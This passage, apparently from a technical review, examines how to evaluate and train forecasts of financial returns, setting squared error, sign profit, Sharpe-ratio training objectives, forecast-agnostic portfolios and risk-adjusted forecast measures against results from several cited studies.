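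*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset value to show that an ill-matched score can favor bad forecasts. A statistician who knew the true process forecast the mean each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had the lowest absolute error by a narrow margin, because the value usually lies far below its mean, and easily the lowest percentage error. When each error was divided by the forecast instead of the outcome, the optimist had the lowest error.

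### Squared error as regret over every hurdle

Squared error also has a direct link with trading, which Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, work out. Suppose that an investor can buy an asset only by giving up a return of $\theta$, perhaps as a trading cost or as interest on a safe alternative. The investor buys if the forecast exceeds this hurdle. An investor who stays out when the return is above the hurdle misses $r-\theta$, and one who buys when it is below loses $\theta-r$. Either way, regret arises only if the hurdle lies between the forecast and the return. If $f$ is below $r$, adding up twice the regret over all such hurdles gives

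$$\int_f^r 2(r-\theta)\,d\theta = (r-f)^2$$

and the same holds when $f$ is above $r$. Squared error is therefore twice the total regret of a crowd of investors, one for each possible hurdle, who all rely on the same forecast.

The sign strategy corresponds to the investor whose hurdle is zero. Its profit is $|r|$ when the sign is right and $-|r|$ when it is wrong, which equals $|r|$ minus twice that investor's regret. Ranking forecasts by sign profit is therefore the same as ranking them by regret at $\theta = 0$, which ignores investors with other hurdles.

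The table applies this to the running example, with the ideal forecast and the two faulty ones that had the same R². Each figure is an investor's average gain, in basis points a day, from using the forecast instead of a forecast of zero.

| Hurdle (basis points) | Ideal | Oversized | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −0.10 |

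At a hurdle of zero, the oversized forecast is as good as the ideal one. At 4 basis points, it leads the investor to make many purchases that aren't worth their cost. The noisy forecast does more damage than the oversized one at low hurdles and less at high ones, and over all hurdles the two do equal damage.

Ehm and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every consistent scoring rule for the expected return is a weighted sum of these regrets. Squared error weights all hurdles equally, and other rules weight some more than others. If one forecast has lower regret at every hurdle, as the ideal forecast does here, it scores better under every consistent rule. Otherwise the ranking depends on the weights, and Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the regret against the hurdle in a Murphy diagram. A researcher who knows the likely trading costs could put all the weight on hurdles of that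 size. With weight only on hurdles of up to 4 basis points, the score would still penalise the oversized forecast for its exaggeration but would rank it above the noisy one.

An investor's payoff can also change what the forecaster should predict. If the investor pays 50 percent tax on profits and cannot deduct losses, the right number to compare with the hurdle is an average that counts shortfalls twice as heavily as gains, which is lower than the expected return.

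Granger and Pesaran (2000), in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, had already argued for tying forecast evaluation to decisions. They noted that meteorologists did this but textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it. Their basic case has two states and two actions, such as a market that rises or falls and an investor who buys or doesn't. If the investor gains 1 from a rise and loses 2 from a fall, they should buy only when the probability of a rise is above two thirds, whereas the hit rate uses a threshold of one half.

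They also connect the market-timing tests used in finance to the Kuipers score from meteorology, which is the share of rises that the forecaster called correctly minus the share of falls that the forecaster called rises. The earlier forecaster, who missed 33 of 40 falls but only 3 of 60 rises, scores 95 percent minus 82.5 percent, or 12.5 points, while someone who always says "up" scores zero.

### OFTER's choice by past profit

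Michael and colleagues run 21 candidate models side by side. Eleven weight all past days in the search window by their similarity to today. Nine average the returns that followed the $k$ most similar days, with $k$ from 1 to 50. The last is an ordinary regression. Each day the pipeline uses the candidate with the lowest total loss so far. For most data the loss can be squared or absolute error, but for returns it is minus the profit.

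Plain squared error would work badly here. With the running example's returns, a forecast based on one past day has a standard deviation of about 1 percent, and one based on 50 days about 0.14 percent. Their variances are about 1 and 0.02 in squared percent, while the total predictable variance is 0.0004. Squared error would therefore favour the smoothest candidate almost regardless of which one contained information.

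Choosing by profit avoids this, but the choice is noisy. Suppose one of the 21 candidates has a correlation of 0.02 with the return, and the other 20 are independent and have no predictive value. After 3,500 days, the good candidate would have the highest sign profit about 21 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for picking at random. Choosing by correlation would find it about 27 percent of the time. The real candidates overlap heavily, so chance affects them in similar ways. This makes the best one easier to identify than in the example, but also reduces the gain from choosing it.

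Profit doesn't depend on the size of a forecast, so choosing models on profit may produce forecasts whose sizes mean little. The pipeline handles each fund separately, so it could use a single past day for one fund and 50 for another. The first fund's forecasts would then be about seven times as large, for reasons unrelated to confidence. The portfolios from Q2 to Q5 select funds by the size of their forecasts, which may partly explain why profit rose so unevenly between them. Rescaling each candidate's forecasts by a regression of returns on its past forecasts would fix this.

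### Training on the Sharpe ratio

A network trained on the Sharpe ratio takes in the predictors and outputs a position. The training program multiplies positions by returns, calculates the ratio over a batch of days, and adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that raises it. According to *KellyBoost* (Li, 2026), such work has relied almost entirely on neural networks because they can learn by following gradients. Earlier papers first maximised the Sharpe ratio, then turned to other objectives that avoid estimating how assets move together, and then to rules for sharing out risk.

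One advantage of training on profit is that the objective can include trading costs. *DeePM* (2026), a system for trading across asset classes, maximises the Sharpe ratio of returns after costs. It justifies this choice partly by the Sharpe ratio's link to the t-statistic, but the usual significance thresholds no longer apply to results on the training data, because the model was trained to maximise that ratio.

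Sign profit is harder to train on because a small change in a forecast almost never changes its sign, so the gradient is almost always zero. Most objectives therefore use a position that changes smoothly with the forecast. *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization* (2026) notes that even then, a loss based only on the decision can have noisy or vanishing gradients, and adds a squared-error term to steady the training.

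A linear model shows the trade-off between aim and noise exactly. Let $x_t$ be the list of predictors and let the position be a weighted sum of them. Leaving out the intercept, the weights under the two objectives are

$$b_{\text{squared error}} = \Big(\sum_t x_t x_t^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\sum_t x_t r_t, \qquad b_{\text{Sharpe}} \propto \Big(\sum_t r_t^2\, x_t x_t^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\sum_t x_t r_t$$

The last sum appears in both objectives and contains the profits from trading each predictor alone. The objectives differ only in the matrix. Squared error uses how the predictors vary together, while the Sharpe ratio uses how the profits from them vary together, which is what matters to a trader. If volatility is constant, both matrices lead to the same weights given enough data. With limited data, the Sharpe ratio's matrix is less precise. For a single predictor independent of the return, the average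 of $x^2r^2$ is twice as noisy as the average of $x^2$ when both are normal, and almost four times as noisy when the return has a kurtosis of 10.

Training on the Sharpe ratio helps when volatility changes predictably. In the earlier example, where the average return was constant but some days were calm and others turbulent, training on squared error would lead to a constant forecast and a Sharpe ratio of 0.44, while the best positions had a ratio of 0.92. But a trader could reach the same positions by adding a separate volatility forecast. Squared error also partly rewards profit. If the position equals the forecast, the improvement in squared error over a zero forecast is twice the profit minus the squared position. The squared term discourages large positions when the model's inputs predict little, and the Sharpe ratio has no such penalty.

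### Comparisons on the same data

In *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading*, Khubiyev, Semenov and colleagues (2025) trained the same networks with different objectives. They used data on 61 cryptocurrencies from 2022 to mid-2025 and simulated trading once a day without costs. The table shows some of their results.

| Model and objective | Sharpe ratio | Daily turnover | Profit (%) |
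|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.10 | 1.43 | 29.6 |
| LSTM, logarithm of the largest drawdown | 1.76 | 0.17 | 16.2 |
| LSTM, Sharpe-type ratio | 1.36 | 0.10 | 12.8 |
| Reversal rule without training | 1.24 | 0.12 | 24.5 |
| LSTM, squared error | −0.46 | 0.22 | −6.0 |

The largest drawdown is the biggest fall in accumulated profit from a previous peak. Among the LSTMs, the gap in Sharpe ratio between the Sharpe-type and squared-error objectives is 1.82. If the two models' profits were unrelated, the standard error of that gap would be about 0.76 even if the test had covered the full three and a half years, and 1.41 if it had covered one year. Linear regression, which normally minimises squared error, has the highest Sharpe ratio in the table. Khubiyev and colleagues attribute this to favourable market conditions and point to its high turnover. The LSTM with the Sharpe-type objective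 would indeed break even at trading costs about six times as high as linear regression would.

Their Sharpe-type objective also divides average profit by the variance of profit instead of its standard deviation, to make the gradients smoother. They describe it as insensitive to position size, but doubling every position halves this ratio. Their results are therefore evidence about a family of trading objectives, not quite about the Sharpe ratio.

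Other studies also favour portfolio-based objectives. *A Learnable Wavelet Transformer for Long-Short Equity Trading and Risk-Adjusted Return Optimization* (2026) tested one network with and without a Sharpe term, keeping the architecture, data and training schedule the same and averaging over ten random starts. The Sharpe term improved risk-adjusted results and often the return too. Averaging over random starts reduces the effect of luck in training but not in the test period, which all the runs share. Both versions also used profit on validation data to decide when to stop training. *Signature-Informed Transformer for Asset Allocation* (2025) found higher Sharpe ratios for training on the portfolio decision than for training on forecasts, with a wider gap for 50 American stocks than for 40. Its explanation is that an optimiser can turn tiny ranking errors into a different set of largest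 holdings.

The results are less clear in *On Evaluating Loss Functions for Stock Ranking* (2025), which trained one transformer on S&P 500 stocks with squared error and with several objectives that reward correct ordering. The best ranking objective earned 16.2 percent a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75, and squared error did worse than several of the others. But most of the objectives hardly differed on measures of predictive quality. The portfolio held only five stocks, about 1 percent of those forecast, so luck could easily produce such differences in trading results. In *A Novel Loss Function for Deep Learning Based Daily Stock Trading System* (2025), squared error led to a higher annual return than the new trading objective but a slightly lower Sharpe ratio.

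Li's study is the most careful of these comparisons. It divides money among eight assets to maximise the long-run growth rate of wealth, $\text{mean}(\log(1+w^{\top}r))$, where $w$ is the list of portfolio shares. Li developed the models on data up to 2012 and tested them once, on 2013 to 2026. A boosted-tree model and a neural network were each trained either on the growth objective or on classification as a substitute, with two sets of input features. The growth objective did better in all four comparisons. Its average advantage was 0.18 percentage points per 20-day decision, or about 2.3 points a year. With costs of 20 basis points, the advantage rose to 0.25 points per decision because the growth models traded less.

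In Li's comparison, an ordinary two-stage method, which forecasts returns by squared error and then optimises the portfolio, did better than every model trained directly on growth. None of the individual gaps was statistically clear after 13.6 years. Li argues that squared-error forecasts shrink towards zero, so the optimiser holds moderate portfolios, while the growth objective leads to concentrated bets on badly estimated returns. When Li let the search choose a higher risk aversion, it picked a value close to that of the plain growth objective, because nothing in the selection data favoured caution. Deleting one of several thousand training rows could change the share held in one asset by several percentage points.

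*Covariance-Aware Transformers for Quadratic Programming and Decision Making* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its toy model with two assets, direct training beats a two-stage method because the trained model shrinks a noisy estimate of the difference in returns. But the two-stage method uses the raw historical average, and a forecaster trained on squared error would learn the same shrinkage. If an asset's true average return varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 basis points a day, a one-year average has a standard error of 6.3 basis points, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 9 percent of that average. In both studies, the approach that shrinks more does better, whichever objective produces the shrinkage.

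For weak signals, the evidence favours training models by squared error on returns scaled by volatility, and using profit only to choose among a few finished models. Training on profit makes more sense when costs, position limits or links between assets matter so much that forecast accuracy is a poor guide to portfolio quality, but it needs more data. Neither training nor model selection should use the test data.

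### Portfolios without a return forecast

In *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, Guo and Wachter (2026) propose a way to test a predictor without estimating how large the return will be. Each month they build a position in the American stock market based on one predictor, such as the dividend yield.

1. Subtract the predictor's average over all past months, and make the position proportional to the result.
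2. Reverse the position if this strategy has lost money so far.
3. Scale the position so that past profits would have had a standard deviation of 5 percent a month, and cap it at three times capital in either direction.

The position still grows with the predictor, but the strategy uses past returns only to set a direction and the scale. It therefore falls between the sign strategy and the proportional strategy.

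Guo and Wachter applied the method to 46 published predictors. Slightly more than half had a negative out-of-sample R², but the portfolios earned an average of 16 basis points a month beyond what their market exposure explained (t = 4.57). A portfolio that averaged all the strategies earned 36 basis points (t = 2.87). The lower t-statistic is safer to rely on because all the strategies trade the same market in the same months.

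They attribute the gap between the two measures to estimation error, which lowers the measured R² by about one over the number of observations used for fitting. They estimate the average true R² at 0.14 percent, while the reduction is 0.20 percentage points with 500 months of data, so genuine predictors should often have a negative measured R². In simulations calibrated to such weak predictability, the typical average R² was −0.22 percent, but a test based on the portfolios' average profit detected the predictability about 95 percent of the time.

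The new portfolios also did better than ones that scaled positions by the estimated regression coefficient. In real data, they added 5 basis points a month (t = 3.61) to a combination of the market and the coefficient-based portfolios, while the coefficient-based portfolios added nothing to the new ones. In the simulations, the coefficient-based portfolios took their largest risks early, when the estimates were noisiest, and began to add to the new portfolios only with twenty times as much data.

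Profits were close to zero after the predictors were published, so the results don't support trading on published predictors today. But the portfolios made money in data that predate each original study's sample, which makes it less likely that the predictors were flukes researchers found by searching.

### Risk-adjusted forecast gains

*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) instead applies trading measures to forecast errors. The return in each period is the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss, usually in squared error. The forecast Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. If returns are uncorrelated over time, multiplying this ratio by $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of periods, gives the standard Diebold–Mariano test statistic for equal accuracy. The Sortino ratio divides the average return by the typical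 size of the negative returns alone, so it does not penalise unusually large gains.

For economic data, risk-adjusted measures add information. In forecasts of unemployment four quarters ahead, a random forest and a neural network reduced squared error by 20 and 18 percent compared with a simple benchmark, but their Sortino ratios were 4.8 and 0.5 because the network's failures were much worse. Across the 48,000 monthly series of the M4 forecasting competition, however, average and risk-adjusted rankings broadly agreed.

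For returns, these ratios have the same weakness as squared error. In the running example, the yearly forecast Sharpe ratio is 0.16 for the ideal forecast and −0.16 for the oversized one. With the Clark–West adjustment, both become 0.32, the ratio of the proportional strategy.

Goulet Coulombe's Edge Ratio is riskier to use for returns, because on noisy data it can give high scores to bold forecasts. In each period, it compares a model with the best of its rivals. It then divides the total of the model's wins by the total of its shortfalls and multiplies by the number of rivals, so that a model with no special advantage should score about 1. If nine forecasters always predict zero and a tenth predicts plus or minus 0.1 percent at random, the tenth has the best forecast on nearly half the days and gets an Edge Ratio of about 8, despite having no skill.

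### Measures by purpose

The table matches the main uses of a score to the measures that suit them.

| Purpose | Measure | Reason | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a model | Squared error on returns divided by a volatility forecast | Only the expected value minimises it, and it penalises forecasts that are too large | Shrink the estimates; add a profit term only if costs or constraints shape the portfolio |
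| Comparing models | Correlation with scaled returns, or the difference in profit under one trading rule on the same days | Neither depends on the overall scale of the forecasts, and shared luck cancels out | Use R² instead if someone will act on the forecasts at face value |
| Judging tradability | Break-even cost and Sharpe ratio after costs | They reflect turnover, volatility and the trading rule | Use data that played no part in fitting or choosing, and allow for order size |
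| Detecting any skill | t-statistic of the proportional strategy's profit, which equals the Clark–West statistic against a zero forecast | It needs a quarter of the data that a plain comparison of squared errors needs for an ideal forecast | Subtract what a passive position would earn, and allow for the number of models tried |
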